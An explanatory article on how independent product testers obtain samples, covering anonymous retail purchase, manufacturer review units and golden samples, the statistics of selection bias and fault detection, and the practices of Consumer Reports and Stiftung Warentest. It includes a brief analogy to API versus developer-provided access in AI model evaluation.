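# Anonymous retail purchase and manufacturer-supplied samples in product testing

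## How testers obtain what they test, and what can go wrong

Independent product testing is the examination of goods by someone other than their maker. Consumer organisations and magazines test products to help people choose between them, and public authorities test them to check that they comply with the law. The published verdict usually covers a whole model, such as a television, car or power supply, made in thousands or millions, but the laboratory has tested only one unit, or perhaps three or four. These units are the test sample, and the verdict holds for buyers only to the extent that the sample was chosen fairly.

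### Four ways to get a test sample

Anonymous retail purchase means buying the test sample through ordinary sales channels, at the ordinary price, without revealing that it will be tested. The American organisation Consumer Reports works this way, as does the review site RTINGS.com, which says it aims to test what most of its readers would get. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, does the same for cars already on sale. According to Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*, the programme needs up to four cars for an assessment and generally buys them anonymously from one or more dealers. To keep the manufacturer from influencing which cars are chosen, Euro NCAP reveals the vehicle identification numbers only once the cars are at the laboratory. The manufacturer then has to confirm the cars' specification.

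Most publications save money by accepting review units, which the manufacturer gives or lends to them. Car makers, for example, maintain press fleets of cars to lend to journalists. In *You Asked*, Denison explains why he borrows the televisions he reviews for the site Digital Trends. He estimates that buying, storing, insuring and reselling them would cost at least $85,000 a year, though he does not break the figure down, and he thinks a shop would blacklist him after he had bought and returned a television twice. Borrowing also gets him televisions before they go on sale and gives him access to the engineers who designed them. Loan terms vary. Reviewers for the hi-fi magazine Stereophile must return a product as soon as the company asks and may never sell it, but companies usually let them buy it for slightly more than half the retail price.

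The tester can also draw the sample from stock that the maker still holds. DrivingElectric reports that for cars that have not yet reached dealers, Euro NCAP picks early production cars at random, either from the production line or from a list the manufacturer provides. The manufacturer decides which cars go on the list, so it can influence the selection. Public authorities can also draw samples as part of market surveillance, in which they check that products already on sale meet the law.

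Finally, a tester can borrow from an owner. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) borrows about 150 privately owned vehicles a year and tests them in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to see whether their emissions controls still work after several years on the road. EPA (2024) explained in a letter to owners that a contractor finds the cars. EPA usually pays $20 a day plus the use of another car, or $50 a day without one. Staff contact willing owners in the order they replied, ask about 30 questions on the vehicle's condition and maintenance, and take the first three cars that pass. If any of them fails its test, EPA recruits two more. No car company picks these vehicles, but the sample is not random, because people who answer such letters and pass a maintenance questionnaire probably look after their cars better than most.

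US rules also require manufacturers to test customers' cars after roughly one year and five years in service. The Autopian describes a letter in which Honda offered an owner $150 and a loan car for taking part. Because the cars are borrowed from owners, manufacturers cannot use specially built ones, though Honda still recruits the owners and tests the cars.

### Three separate questions

A buyer who relies on a test needs to know whether the sample matches what shops sell today, whether it will match what they sell later, and whether the tester was free to publish a bad result. A way of getting samples can settle one of these questions and leave the other two open, though people tend to treat all three as a single question of independence.

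The clearest case of a tested unit not matching the product now on sale is the golden sample, a unit the maker has selected or prepared to perform better than the typical unit sold. The term was in use by 2013, when *AMD denies sending 'golden sample' R290 cards to reviewers* (Tyson, 2013) reported the chip maker's denial. A sample can also differ from the retail product without any such intent. Companies short of time before a launch send reviewers preproduction hardware, and a VentureBeat columnist complained that reviewers then have to guess which faults the finished product will still have.

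Products sold under one name sometimes come from two different manufacturers. TechPowerUp described this happening with the B3 series of power supplies from the American brand EVGA. The unit that EVGA sent to the review site JonnyGuru was made by Super Flower and showed no fire hazard. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware bought his unit in a shop, and it was made by RSY and had poorer build quality. One of the Tom's Hardware units had already "created fireworks". The account does not establish that EVGA deliberately chose the better version for reviewers, but a buyer who relied on the favourable review could still have received the RSY version.

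Ensuring that a tested product matches those sold later is harder, because a purchase made in the launch month cannot show what the factory will do the next year. The main danger is silent component substitution, in which the maker changes the parts after launch without changing the product's name or telling buyers. Anonymous purchase protects against this only if the tester buys the product again later. EPA's tests of borrowed cars instead show how the same unit ages in an owner's hands.

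A tester's freedom to publish depends less on the unit tested than on the tester's relationship with its maker. A reviewer who borrows products will need more loans, which the maker can refuse. Denison insists that television brands have no influence over what he writes and that most know not to try. Stereophile adopted a formal rule in late 1988 that once a writer has begun a review, nothing can stop its publication. The rule followed a run of faulty samples and its editor's discovery of how often reviewers at other audio magazines appeared to collude with manufacturers. Both accounts come from the testers themselves. Still, announcing a rule in advance helps somewhat, because readers and rival magazines can notice when a promised review never appears. Testers who buy at retail have less need of such a rule because they don't depend on loans, though they may still want early information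 or advertising from the maker.

### How much a selected unit can flatter a product

Suppose that the quality of a model's units varies normally (along the usual bell curve) around an average, with standard deviation σ, and that the maker measures *n* units and sends the best. Any of the *n* may turn out to be the best, and it is the best if the other *n* − 1 all fall below it. That reasoning gives the expected advantage over the average unit, in standard deviations:

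$$E_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the chance that a random unit falls below x. By symmetry, this is exactly half the expected gap between the best and the worst of the *n* units (Cook 2022, *Order statistics for normal distributions*). Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives that gap as 1.128 standard deviations for two units, 3.078 for ten and 5.015 for a hundred. Halving these gives 0.56, 1.54 and 2.51, which agree with the exact values in Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

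Each additional unit tested therefore improves the expected best result by less. Testing ten units instead of two raises it by almost a full standard deviation, and it takes another ninety units to raise it by about the same amount again. The best of ten units is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above average, which roughly one buyer in 16 would match or beat. For the best of 100, the figure is 2.51 standard deviations, which about one buyer in 165 would match or beat.

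The formula applies when the maker selects units by the same quantity the reviewer will measure. If the maker's quick factory check correlates only 0.5 with the reviewer's score, the expected gain halves. The formula also covers only selection. A maker that tunes a unit or fits better parts is not limited to what the production line yields.

Denison has two replies to the worry about golden samples. First, he says that units of the same model vary too little for a good one to outperform the next model up in the range. This seems plausible for televisions, though he offers no measurements. He adds that some of the sets he has received had visible flaws, so not every loaned set is a golden sample. Second, he argues that comparing each brand's best unit with the other brands' best units is still fair.

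That second argument works only if all the brands are equally selective about the samples they send and have equally consistent factories. Two television models might both average 1,000 nits of brightness, with standard deviations of 20 and 60 nits. The brightest of ten sets would typically reach about 1,031 nits for the consistent brand and 1,092 for the erratic one. Comparing those two sets would favor the erratic brand, although its buyers get no more light on average and are more likely to get a dim set.

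The distortion may be impossible to see in a single review. The better of two units is, in root-mean-square terms, as far from the model's average as one unit bought at random. Over many reviews, however, random errors tend to cancel, while selection shifts the average result in the maker's favour.

### What a random purchase still misses

Buying at random removes the selection bias but not the chance error. About one in three units differs from its model's average by more than a standard deviation, and averaging four units only halves the typical error. Faults are even harder to detect. If a share *p* of units is faulty and the tester buys *k* units independently, the chance that none is faulty is (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 5% fault rate, a tester who buys one unit misses the fault 95% of the time, and a tester who buys three misses it about 86% of the time.

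| Share of units with the fault | Missed with 1 unit | Missed with 3 units | Missed with 5 units | Missed with 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

A tester would need 45 units to have a 90% chance of finding a fault that affects 5% of them. That figure assumes faults occur independently, but a bad batch may go to one shop, so testing three units from the same shelf can reveal little more than testing one. Small samples work well for finding design faults, which affect all or most units. EPA's sequence of three cars and then two more suits that purpose. It has a good chance of catching an emissions system that fails in half the cars of a class, but would usually miss one that fails in 5%.

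A defect rate of 5% is plausible. RTINGS.com (2024), in *Out-of-Spec Policy*, counted 2 defective units among the 44 televisions it bought in 2016 and 1 among 122 headphones. These units were too broken to use. The site returns such units untested and buys replacements, so its scores describe only working products. It would like to test many units from many shops but says it cannot afford to.

If a unit works but performs below par, the tester has no way of knowing, so RTINGS.com relies on the brand to point this out. When a brand objects that a unit is out of specification, the site adds a warning to the review, buys a second unit from a different retailer and repeats the tests that might come out better. If the second unit is significantly better, it replaces the first in the review. If it is no better, the brand loses the right to object for a year, or until the site has reviewed ten more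 of the brand's units in that product group, whichever comes first.

The penalty discourages idle complaints, but the procedure still biases results upwards. Brands will object to units that are worse than normal but not to those that are better, and RTINGS.com concedes that it has no remedy yet for the latter. The bias is limited, because a review that ends up with the better of two random units cannot gain more than the 0.56 standard deviations calculated above, well short of what a maker could gain by choosing from ten.

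### The international guide on comparative testing

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out principles for this kind of work in ISO/IEC Guide 46, first published in 1985. ISO reviewed and confirmed the current edition, *Comparative testing of consumer products and related services* (2017), in 2022.

Under the guide, testers should make every reasonable effort to choose products that reflect what is or will be on the market, or else explain the limits of their selection. They may consult manufacturers about what is or will be available. Test samples should be the same as the units that consumers can buy or soon will be able to buy. Testers should select them at random and take care that "special samples are not introduced". Results should represent the product as offered on the market at the time of sampling,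 the product should still be available when the results come out, and the report should make clear when the tester acquired the samples. That date lets later readers judge whether the verdict may be outdated. The clause on sampling does not require anonymous purchase, so a tester who picked samples at random from a manufacturer's warehouse could satisfy it.

ISO also accepts that comparative testing often relies on one sample. It assumes that every sample falls within the manufacturer's quality limits, and recommends getting a new one if there is substantial doubt. Given the arithmetic above, this assumption is convenient, but it is sound for a well-run factory and weak for an erratic one. ISO says a manufacturer that disputes a result should promptly supply data showing that the result is wrong or exceptional. For exceptional results, it advises taking further samples.

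The guide's annex distinguishes comparative testing from conformity testing and market surveillance, which have a different purpose. An authority wants to know whether a product meets a standard or a law. The result is pass or fail, so it is little help in judging which product is best. Conformity tests belong in accredited laboratories, all of which should get the same result. A consumer organisation wants finer distinctions, often a ranking from best to worst, on qualities such as convenience that standards may leave out. Its methods have to be repeatable enough to rank products consistently, and it generally uses a single laboratory for the whole comparison. Checking how stable a product's quality is, as quality control does, requires many samples of the same model, so a good place in a magazine's ranking is no evidence of a low fault rate.

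### The same terms for AI models

Testers can reach an artificial-intelligence model through the public API, the paid interface through which any customer can send requests to the model from a program. This is the closest equivalent to buying from a shop. Developer-provided access, which the developer grants to a chosen evaluator and ordinary customers do not have, is closer to a review unit. A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers produced by training, and copies of the same weights do not differ the way two televisions do. Whether an AI test sample matches what customers get therefore depends mostly on which version and which serving configuration produced the answers. A provider may serve several versions under similar names. The serving configuration is everything around the weights that affects the output, such as the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions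 to the model), filters, numerical precision and the reasoning budget (how much computation the model may use before it answers).

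## Consumer Reports and its secret shoppers

Consumer Reports is an American nonprofit that began testing products in 1936. It carries no advertising and gets most of its money from members' subscriptions and donations. It buys its test samples anonymously at retail, from ice cream to pickup trucks.

### From the shop to the laboratory

According to Consumer Reports' *Research & Testing*, staff first gather data on the market and on what members care about, then decide on the test methods and schedule. Employees or freelance "secret shoppers" then buy the products at full retail price from the same places consumers do. They buy house paint and food in several parts of the country because these products can vary with climate or region.

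Consumerist, a news site that Consumer Reports owned, published a recruitment notice for freelance shoppers in *Always Wanted To Be A Mystery Shopper?* (2011). The job paid $12 an hour for about ten hours a month. Applicants had to live within about 20 miles of large stores, know how to use a spreadsheet and enjoy hunting for products with hard-to-read dates and codes. They also had to promise never to use the name Consumer Reports to get special treatment. The rate was still $12, plus mileage, in Consumerist's *Consumer Reports Hiring Secret Shoppers In 4 States* (2013).

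Consumer Reports had 94 secret shoppers in 2008, according to Consumerist's *The Secret Lives Of Consumer Reports Secret Shoppers* (2008), which summarised a profile in Wired. One of them, Jon, had to find nine pints of ice cream from the same production line and date. When a shelf stacker objected to the pints piled on the floor, Jon chanted about counting the vanilla until the man gave up and left. Boing Boing (2008) quoted Jon's account of buying five different washing machines, when he said that his father, a landlord, had let the tenants choose their brands.

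The shoppers' anonymity probably makes little difference in a supermarket, because the stock is already on the shelf. It matters more when a seller could fetch a different unit from the back or alert the manufacturer.

The matching pints were presumably meant to give every taster the same ice cream, but testing pints from a single batch shows little about the factory's other output. With paint, Consumer Reports instead spreads its purchases out because it wants to capture the variation.

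The goods go to the laboratories in Yonkers, New York. After testing, Consumer Reports sells them to its own staff. Sheridan's *Tried and trusted* describes an internal auction, and News4Jax's *How Consumer Reports testing actually works* adds that there are several a year and they include cars.

### Why it refuses samples

Sue Perry, who edited the organisation's magazine ShopSmart, told News4Jax that Consumer Reports has bought every product it tests since it started in 1936. She said this was so that readers would never doubt that they were its first customer. Her argument is about loyalty, which bears on the tester's freedom to publish a bad result. Sheridan focuses on the sample itself, saying that secret buying makes it harder for manufacturers to supply cherry-picked units.

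For cars, Consumer Reports gives both reasons and adds a third. It wants to test the trim and options that people buy, but carmakers prefer to lend the versions they want to show off. Even a loaned car that is typical of its trim can mislead if most buyers choose a cheaper trim. Buying the car solves this only if the tester picks the right version, so the staff also study which trims are most relevant to members.

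Consumer Reports refuses samples from manufacturers but still deals with them in other ways. Around 2008, WardsAuto reported that people from the industry visited the test track about once a week, often to look at the data behind a bad review. Consumer Reports also sells subscriptions to its test and survey data, including to manufacturers. Subscribers have no say over which unit a shopper buys, and Consumer Reports says that companies have no influence on its analyses. But some of its income comes from the firms it rates, so buying its own samples doesn't by itself establish its independence.

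Buying products anonymously also doesn't prevent lawsuits. By the time of the WardsAuto article, companies had sued Consumer Reports a dozen times over bad ratings, but it had never lost a case or paid a settlement. Suzuki was one of the companies that sued, after Consumer Reports judged its Samurai prone to tip over in extreme manoeuvres.

### The car programme

Cars are the most expensive products Consumer Reports tests, and the ones for which it describes its routine most fully. It now buys about 50 a year and spent more than $2 million on them in the latest year for which it gives a figure. The number has varied. David Champion, who ran the track from 1997, told the Sun Journal that Consumer Reports had bought 49 cars in one year, and WardsAuto reported nearly 80, for about $3 million, around 2008.

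In *'Consumer Reports' Director Offers An Inside Take On The Car Testing Process* (Glinton, 2019), Jennifer Stockburger, a later head of the track, explained how the organisation buys cars. Many staff members visit five or six dealerships a year and buy a car as ordinary customers. If they suspect a dealer has recognised them, they leave and try another. The name Consumer Reports appears only at the end, on the cheque and the paperwork. By then the buyer has chosen the car and agreed the price, so the dealer has little opportunity to swap it for a better one. Stockburger said dealers have told her they would have treated her much better if they had known who she worked for.

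During check-in at the test centre, a technician drives each new car at a steady 65 mph between two measured points to calibrate the speedometer. Mechanics also inspect the car and correct problems such as poor wheel alignment before the tests, according to a Consumer Reports article reposted as Digitpatrox's *Car Brands With the Highest Road-Test Scores*. This makes comparisons between models fairer, since one badly aligned car would otherwise count against its whole model. It also means the tested car is in slightly better order than the one the dealer handed over. RTINGS.com makes a similar choice when it sends back broken televisions untested.

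Staff then drive the car for 2,000 miles over several weeks to let the engine, tyres and brakes bed in. They commute in it, take children to school and log what they like and dislike. More than 50 tests follow, including braking on wet and dry surfaces, emergency swerves and fuel consumption.

Consumer Reports usually sells a car after about 7,000 miles. When the Sun Journal visited, it offered the car to all its employees by email at 20 to 30 per cent below what it had paid, then drew lots among those who wanted it.

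Testing one car cannot show how often a model breaks down, so Consumer Reports combines its road-test results with safety measures and with reliability and satisfaction data from its owner surveys. It invites roughly 3 million members a year to answer its product surveys. Occasionally the surveys and the car it bought reveal the same fault. In 2018, for example, Tesla Model 3 owners reported problems with the glass, and the rear windscreen of the Model 3 at the test track had also cracked.

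Surveys also have weaknesses. Critics argued in WardsAuto that people who buy a brand with a good reputation might rate it too generously. Champion replied that the sample was huge, at about 1.3 million forms that year. This was a poor answer, because a larger sample reduces random error but not a bias that respondents share. His other evidence was better. The V6 Toyota Camry had fallen below average despite Toyota's reputation, and he said most car makers found that the survey results tracked their own warranty claims.

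### Rented and borrowed cars

Consumer Reports makes an exception to its purchase rule by renting cars from manufacturers to form early impressions of them. Torque News' *Consumer Reports Explains How It Manages New Vehicle Testing Bias* summarises a podcast in which the car team explained the practice. The team cannot buy every version of every model, and the waiting list for a new one can be months long. The rented cars come from the same press fleets that other journalists use, but Consumer Reports insists on paying. Mike Quincy, a member of the team, said that these cars are not used in its analytical testing or its reliability work. The practice continues, and the notes to an episode of Consumer Reports' *Talking Cars (Video) Podcast* on the 2026 Mazda CX-5 refer to "the top trim model we rented".

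Consumer Reports may not always pay to borrow cars. Its *First Drive* of the 2026 Nissan Leaf describes the car as "loaned to us by Nissan" and does not mention a fee. The loaned car was the top version, the Platinum+, which costs $41,930. For its tests, Consumer Reports bought the cheaper SV+ for $37,760. The Platinum+ has an official range of 259 miles and the SV+ has 288, so the loaned car made the Leaf's range look worse than that of the version most relevant to readers.

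The borrowed electric Lexus ES was again the more luxurious car. *The Electrified 2026 Lexus ES Is an Evolved Tradition* (2026) describes how Consumer Reports bought one anonymously from a local dealer for $53,990 and borrowed another, with a sticker price of around $64,000, from Lexus to see the smarter interior and massaging rear seats.

John Goreham, who wrote the Torque News article, thinks makers lend lower trims more often than the team suggested. He had recently driven a basic $23,000 Ford Maverick and had reviewed modest versions of cars from several other brands. He also pointed out that a reviewer can't assess an option the car doesn't have, and that a maker who lends only the most expensive version risks having the highest price appear in every review.

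According to Consumer Reports, a car from a press fleet cannot enter the ratings because they depend on tests of cars it has bought. A press car can still influence readers through first impressions, which are published weeks or months before the rating. These deal largely with materials, comfort and controls, where an expensive trim makes the most difference. The Leaf article does list the two cars separately, under "What we borrowed" and "What we bought".

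### The Fisker Karma

Consumer Reports bought a Fisker Karma from a dealer in early 2012 for $107,850, more than it had ever paid for a test car. The Karma was a plug-in luxury saloon with a petrol engine to recharge its battery. A few days and less than 200 miles later, the dashboard warned of a major fault during the speedometer calibration. According to the account quoted in The Loop's *Fisker Karma breaks down in Consumer Reports testing* (2012), the technician got the car off the track and put it in Park to look up the warning in the owner's manual. After that, the transmission would engage only Park and Neutral, and the dealer had to fetch the car on a flatbed truck.

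Consumer Reports was buying about 80 cars a year when its Fisker Karma became undriveable before finishing check-in. It could not remember this happening with any other car, according to International Business Times' *Fisker Karma*.

The Karma's breakdown is some evidence against a very low fault rate, because if fewer than 5% of Karmas had such a fault, a randomly bought one would have failed less than one time in 20. But Consumer Reports buys 80 cars a year. Even if every car of every make had only a 1-in-1,000 risk of failing at check-in, the magazine would see such a failure about once every 12 or 13 years. The first breakdown in living memory could therefore be bad luck.

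Consumer Reports (2012) reported in September that Fisker had replaced the test car's battery pack and later offered replacements for all 2012 Karmas. That offer makes bad luck a much less likely explanation, because a maker would hardly do that for a defect in one car. The test car also continued to have intermittent trouble with its gauges, warning lights, power windows and radio.

A press car might well have revealed none of this, because a manufacturer can check its loan cars before journalists get them and replace one that fails. Consumer Reports and the dealer's other customers had no such protection. Green Car Reports had road-tested a Karma three weeks before the breakdown and found that it ran fine, but that is weak evidence on its own, since many Karmas presumably ran fine that week.

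Once Consumer Reports had publicised the breakdown, though, its car was no longer anonymous. Fisker knew the car it was repairing would be reviewed, and could have fixed other faults at the same time. Any such repairs were not enough, because the glitches continued and the car scored too low for Consumer Reports to recommend it.

Consumer Reports could have reached much of its final verdict on the Karma with a loaned car. It found that the ride, handling and braking were sound and the interior materials first-class, but that the cabin was cramped, the view out poor and the touch-screen controls badly designed. With the battery flat, the car got only 22 miles per gallon.

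### What buying costs

Consumer Reports expects to spend more than $30 million a year on testing, rating and reviewing over 10,000 products and services, or about $3,000 each. That average is a poor guide to the price of buying samples, because the spending also covers laboratories and staff, and the total includes services, which need no sample in the usual sense. According to a description of its YouTube channel, Consumer Reports tests more than 3,500 products each year. Using that number would raise the average to about $8,600, with the same reservations.

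Anonymity itself costs little. If 94 freelance shoppers each worked ten hours a month at $12 an hour, their wages would total about $135,000 a year, though this is a rough figure because the head count is from 2008 and the pay from 2011. The cars cost over $2 million, or about 7% of the $30 million, but Consumer Reports recovers much of that by reselling them. At the old staff discount of 20 to 30 per cent, it would lose $400,000 to $600,000 a year on resale, or $8,000 to $12,000 a car. Consumer Reports also employs more than 130 researchers and testing experts, who alone would account for $13 million a year if each cost $100,000.

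So most of the money probably goes on testing rather than buying, although Consumer Reports doesn't publish what it spends on buying products other than cars. It can afford to buy when others can't mainly because of its size. Sheridan puts its membership at six million, so the whole $30 million works out at about $5 per member. Denison's estimate of $85,000 a year for buying and reselling televisions is much smaller, but a reviewer or a small site has far fewer readers to share the cost.

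### The wait for a rating

Buying at retail also takes longer, because the tester has to wait until the product is in the shops. A reviewer with a loaned product can often publish before then. Staff then run the car in, which takes 40 days at 50 miles a day, and test it, which took about a month around 2008. At that pace, a car bought on its first day on sale would get its road-test result roughly ten weeks later.

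Recent launches fit this pattern, though their dates are only approximate. *The Freshened Tesla Model Y Includes Improvements but Keeps Some Warts* (2025) gave first impressions in August 2025 of a Model Y that Consumer Reports had bought but not yet broken in. Consumer Reports road-tested the car later and then named the Model Y among its top ten cars for 2026, CBS News reported. It published first impressions of the Lexus ES in July 2026, when it expected to test the car "over the next few weeks", and has since finished those tests.

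The Karma took much longer. Consumer Reports had the car by early March 2012 but did not publish its rating until 25 September, about seven months after Green Car Reports had driven a Karma. The breakdown and repair presumably account for some of the delay.

Buying causes only part of this delay. Consumer Reports already owned the Model Y and the Lexus when it published its first impressions, and it spent the time between those and the full results running the cars in and testing them. It would face the same wait with a loaned car unless it tested less thoroughly. Consumer Reports says most publications spend between a day and a week with a car. Buying adds the time between the first press loans and the day a dealer can deliver a car, which may be months for a model with a long waiting list.

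A recommendation can take even longer. In 2012 the redesigned Ford Escape rose to the top tier of small SUVs in the road tests, but Consumer Reports did not recommend it because it was too new for the owner surveys to show how reliable it was.

Buying anonymously at retail delays Consumer Reports' ratings, which makes them less useful to people who buy at launch. Those buyers have to rely on the maker's claims and reviews of loaned units. If a rating arrives three months after launch, 5% of buyers will already have bought a car that sells at a steady rate for five years. For a television that the maker replaces after a year, the share is a quarter, and more if sales are highest at the start. Launch buyers' need for early reviews also makes early access valuable to reviewers, so a maker can use it as a reward, as Nvidia's withdrawal of review units from the channel Hardware Unboxed illustrates.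 The German organisation Stiftung Warentest also buys anonymously and has the same problem with delay.

Consumer Reports' answer is that people should avoid new and redesigned cars in their first year anyway, because that is when they almost always have the most problems (Tech Brew, 2025). Its example is Tesla, which rose eight places to tenth in the overall brand ranking, largely because its reliability had improved. The Model 3 and Model Y had got over their early build problems, while the new Cybertruck was below average for reliability. Consumer Reports also tells readers to keep forthcoming models on a "possible" list until it has tested them.

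This is a good reply for cars, because a review of a loaned car on launch day can't show first-year reliability either. It is weaker for products sold for only a year, because the model may be gone by the time the evidence is available. Someone whose washing machine has just broken can't wait, but can choose an older model that already has a rating.

Waiting also doesn't guarantee that the rating describes the product a reader will get. When critics complained that Consumer Reports kept changing its mind about the Model 3, Stockburger answered that the car kept changing. Sometimes the testing prompts the change. Champion once showed Ford's chief executive, Alan Mulally, that the tailgate release on the Ford Edge was hard to reach. Ford redesigned the tailgate halfway through the 2007 model year, so later buyers got a better one than Consumer Reports had criticised.

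Software updates complicate testing because they can alter a product that is already in the laboratory. Maria Rerecich, who directed product testing at Consumer Reports, said connected devices can change daily, and that makers often write little more in the release notes than that they fixed some bugs. Her team uses tools to detect changes, but she said it would never get to new products if it retested everything each time.

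## Stiftung Warentest: anonymous purchase and consultation with manufacturers

The German federal parliament established Stiftung Warentest in 1964 to give consumers impartial information. The foundation has since carried out about 6,800 product tests, and it publishes the results on its website, test.de, and in ad-free magazines. Like Consumer Reports, it buys its test samples anonymously in shops. Carmakers often visited Consumer Reports to discuss a bad review after it was published, whereas the foundation involves manufacturers before it starts testing. Industry experts comment on its draft methods, and each manufacturer sees the measurements of its own product before publication.

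The foundation can consult manufacturers about how it tests washing machines and still buy the machines anonymously, because it only has to keep secret which machine it will buy for testing and from which shop.

### From market survey to publication

Much of the detail comes from an industry source, a guide that the Federation of German Industries (BDI, 2009) wrote for the experts industry sends to the foundation's meetings. It quotes the 2008 version of the rules of procedure clause by clause. Stiftung Warentest's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023), lists the same main steps, so the basic procedure has lasted, though individual rules may have changed.

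A planned test first goes to the foundation's Advisory Council, which has six representatives of consumers, six of industry and six independent experts. The Council can propose topics and veto projects. Staff also survey the market by asking manufacturers, importers, dealers and trade associations what is on sale and at what price.

For each comparative test, the foundation then appoints a separate expert board (*Fachbeirat*). Council members nominate candidates, and BDI collects industry's nominations from the trade associations. The foundation chooses the members and aims to include at least one candidate from each of the Council's three groups. Members get the draft test programme at least two weeks before they meet. They discuss what kind of product to cover, which features to test and how, and how much each group of features should count towards the overall grade. They can also suggest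 points for the article.

Board members do not discuss brands or models. In BDI's example, the board may consider whether to test front-loading washing machines that spin at about 1,400 revolutions per minute, but not which manufacturers' machines to use. BDI says the order of the work rules out discussing brands, presumably because the foundation picks the models later. Members must keep the project secret until the results appear. They may consult specialists in their own company or industry, but must bind those specialists to secrecy too.

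The foundation then finalises the test programme and commissions an outside laboratory, which works to its specifications. Before grading the products, the foundation sends each manufacturer the measurements of its own product. According to a later BDI leaflet, a manufacturer can also ask for the finished article one day before the magazine goes on sale.

| Stage | What manufacturers learn | What they do not learn |
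|---|---|---|
| Market survey | The foundation is interested in a type of product | Whether it will test their model |
| Expert board | Industry's members see the product segment, draft methods and weightings | Brands and models |
| Anonymous purchase | Nothing | Shop, date and unit |
| Final programme | Manufacturers of the chosen products learn that they are in the test, and how it will work | Any results |
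| Advance notice | Measurements of their own product, with details identifying the unit | Grades and competitors' results |
| Day before sale | The finished article, if they ask | |
| After publication | They can inspect the laboratory's reports and later buy back the test samples | |

### Whether manufacturers hear before the purchase

Buying anonymously would be less useful if manufacturers learned that their products were in the test before the foundation had bought them. Under the rules that BDI quotes, every manufacturer whose product the foundation intends to include receives the final programme. BDI adds only that this happens at a later point. In its current introduction, Stiftung Warentest mentions the programme before the purchase, but does not say when manufacturers receive it. None of the quoted rules requires the foundation to buy first.

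Companies with an expert on the board probably learn of a purchase in advance. The board helps set the criteria for choosing products, so the foundation presumably buys them after the board meets. An engineer from a washing-machine company would then know weeks ahead that the foundation was about to buy front-loaders. The engineer's colleagues could know too, since the duty of secrecy allows the engineer to consult them.

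A manufacturer warned of a test needs to prepare only one machine if it supplies the review unit, but cheating is harder when the foundation buys from shops. If specially prepared machines make up a share *s* of the stock, a machine bought at random has a probability *s* of being one of them. For an even chance of fooling the test, the manufacturer would have to improve half its stock, so half of all buyers would also get a better machine.

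This protection depends on a large stock and an unpredictable buyer. It is weaker for goods made to order or sold in small numbers, because a manufacturer could single out one unusual order. It is also weaker if the manufacturer knows where the foundation shops. BDI advises industry's experts to discuss, where necessary, the number of samples and how to obtain them at the board meeting. The foundation would be wise to keep that discussion general.

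For services, the foundation can reverse the order. Trained testers pose as customers, and Stiftung Warentest's outline of service tests places both the board's discussion and the mailing to providers in the evaluation stage, after the visits. The rules of procedure also allow the board to meet after the fieldwork. The later disclosure makes sense because a bank or optician that knew about a test could immediately tell its staff to be more careful, whereas a manufacturer cannot improve a washing machine that is already in a laboratory.

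### DIN 66054 and the missing engineers

A tester who buys anonymously loses the manufacturer's technical help. Denison can ask the engineers behind his loaned televisions why a picture looks odd. A laboratory that buys anonymously must work out alone whether its method suits a new technology, whether it has set the product up correctly, and whether a strange reading comes from the design, a faulty unit or its own mistake. Experienced staff will often know, but the risk of error is greatest with new or complicated products, which are also the ones readers most need advice on.

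The foundation makes up for much of this by consulting industry without taking its samples. The experts on the board can object to an unsuitable method before anyone uses it. They can also say which products are identical under different brand names, and the foundation keeps this information confidential on request. BDI wants the methods described in enough detail for a company's own laboratory to repeat them.

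DIN 66054, a standard from the German Institute for Standardization (DIN), sets out the technical rules for comparative product tests. BDI considers it compatible in substance with ISO/IEC Guide 46. Under DIN 66054, the laboratory must follow the manufacturer's installation instructions. If those instructions call for the company's customer service to put an appliance into operation, the expert board should decide how the laboratory will do this properly. This reduces the risk of blaming a product for a setup mistake.

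DIN 66054 also has clauses on how many samples to test and how to obtain them. BDI refers to these clauses without giving a number, and Stiftung Warentest does not say in its introduction how many units it buys. The number seems to depend on the project, since BDI advises raising the question at board meetings.

Advance notice to manufacturers matters most when a single unit might be faulty. DIN 66054 requires the tester to send each manufacturer the main measurements on which its product's rating will depend, if they are reproducible, and to allow reasonable time for comment before publication. The stated purpose is to catch testing errors and faulty samples. The notice should also give the unit's serial number, date of manufacture or other identifying details, where these exist.

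Suppose the laboratory measures a top spin speed of 1,150 revolutions per minute on a machine sold as reaching 1,400. The manufacturer can tell from the measurement that something is wrong, but not what. With the serial number, it can look up the machine in its factory records. If the machine reached 1,400 in its final inspection, the cause may be transport damage or a mistake in the laboratory. If a whole batch received the wrong motor, the fault is real and other buyers have it too. Either way, the manufacturer can send the foundation its evidence and ask for another test. Giving out the serial number at this stage does no harm because, as with Euro NCAP's cars, the manufacturer can no longer alter the machine.

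Notices of this kind are useful because a comparative test covers many products, 15 to 25 according to BDI. If the foundation tested one unit each of 20 models, and 5% of units were faulty, the chance that at least one of the 20 was faulty would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At a fault rate of 1%, it would still be 18%. Some faults are obvious, but testers can easily mistake a unit that works badly for a bad design.

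The notice would be less useful to manufacturers if it contained only impressions, since a company cannot check a verdict that its loudspeaker sounds dull. After discussions in the Advisory Council, the foundation's management promised to support subjective tests of technical products with reproducible measurements and to include the measurements in the notice.

As at RTINGS.com, such corrections tend to raise scores. They also favour companies with good factory records and their own laboratory, which can make a stronger case than a small importer can. Setting aside a faulty unit makes the rating describe the design more fairly, but it hides a fault that buyers would want to know about, since the foundation bought the unit in the kind of shop they use. Testers can limit this problem by publishing both results or by buying several more units to see whether the fault recurs.

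Sometimes a product is too badly damaged to check after a test. In 2023 the foundation ran cordless lawnmowers through an endurance test meant to simulate ten years of use. One caught fire and destroyed the test rig, along with other mowers that had not yet been tested. Only a charred block remained of its battery, and investigators could not find the cause. The foundation published the comparison on schedule but gave none of the mowers an endurance grade. That was fair to the manufacturers, because the fire could have been a rare fault, but it left readers not knowing how durable the mowers were, which no one could have determined from the serial number alone.

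### Continuous Testing

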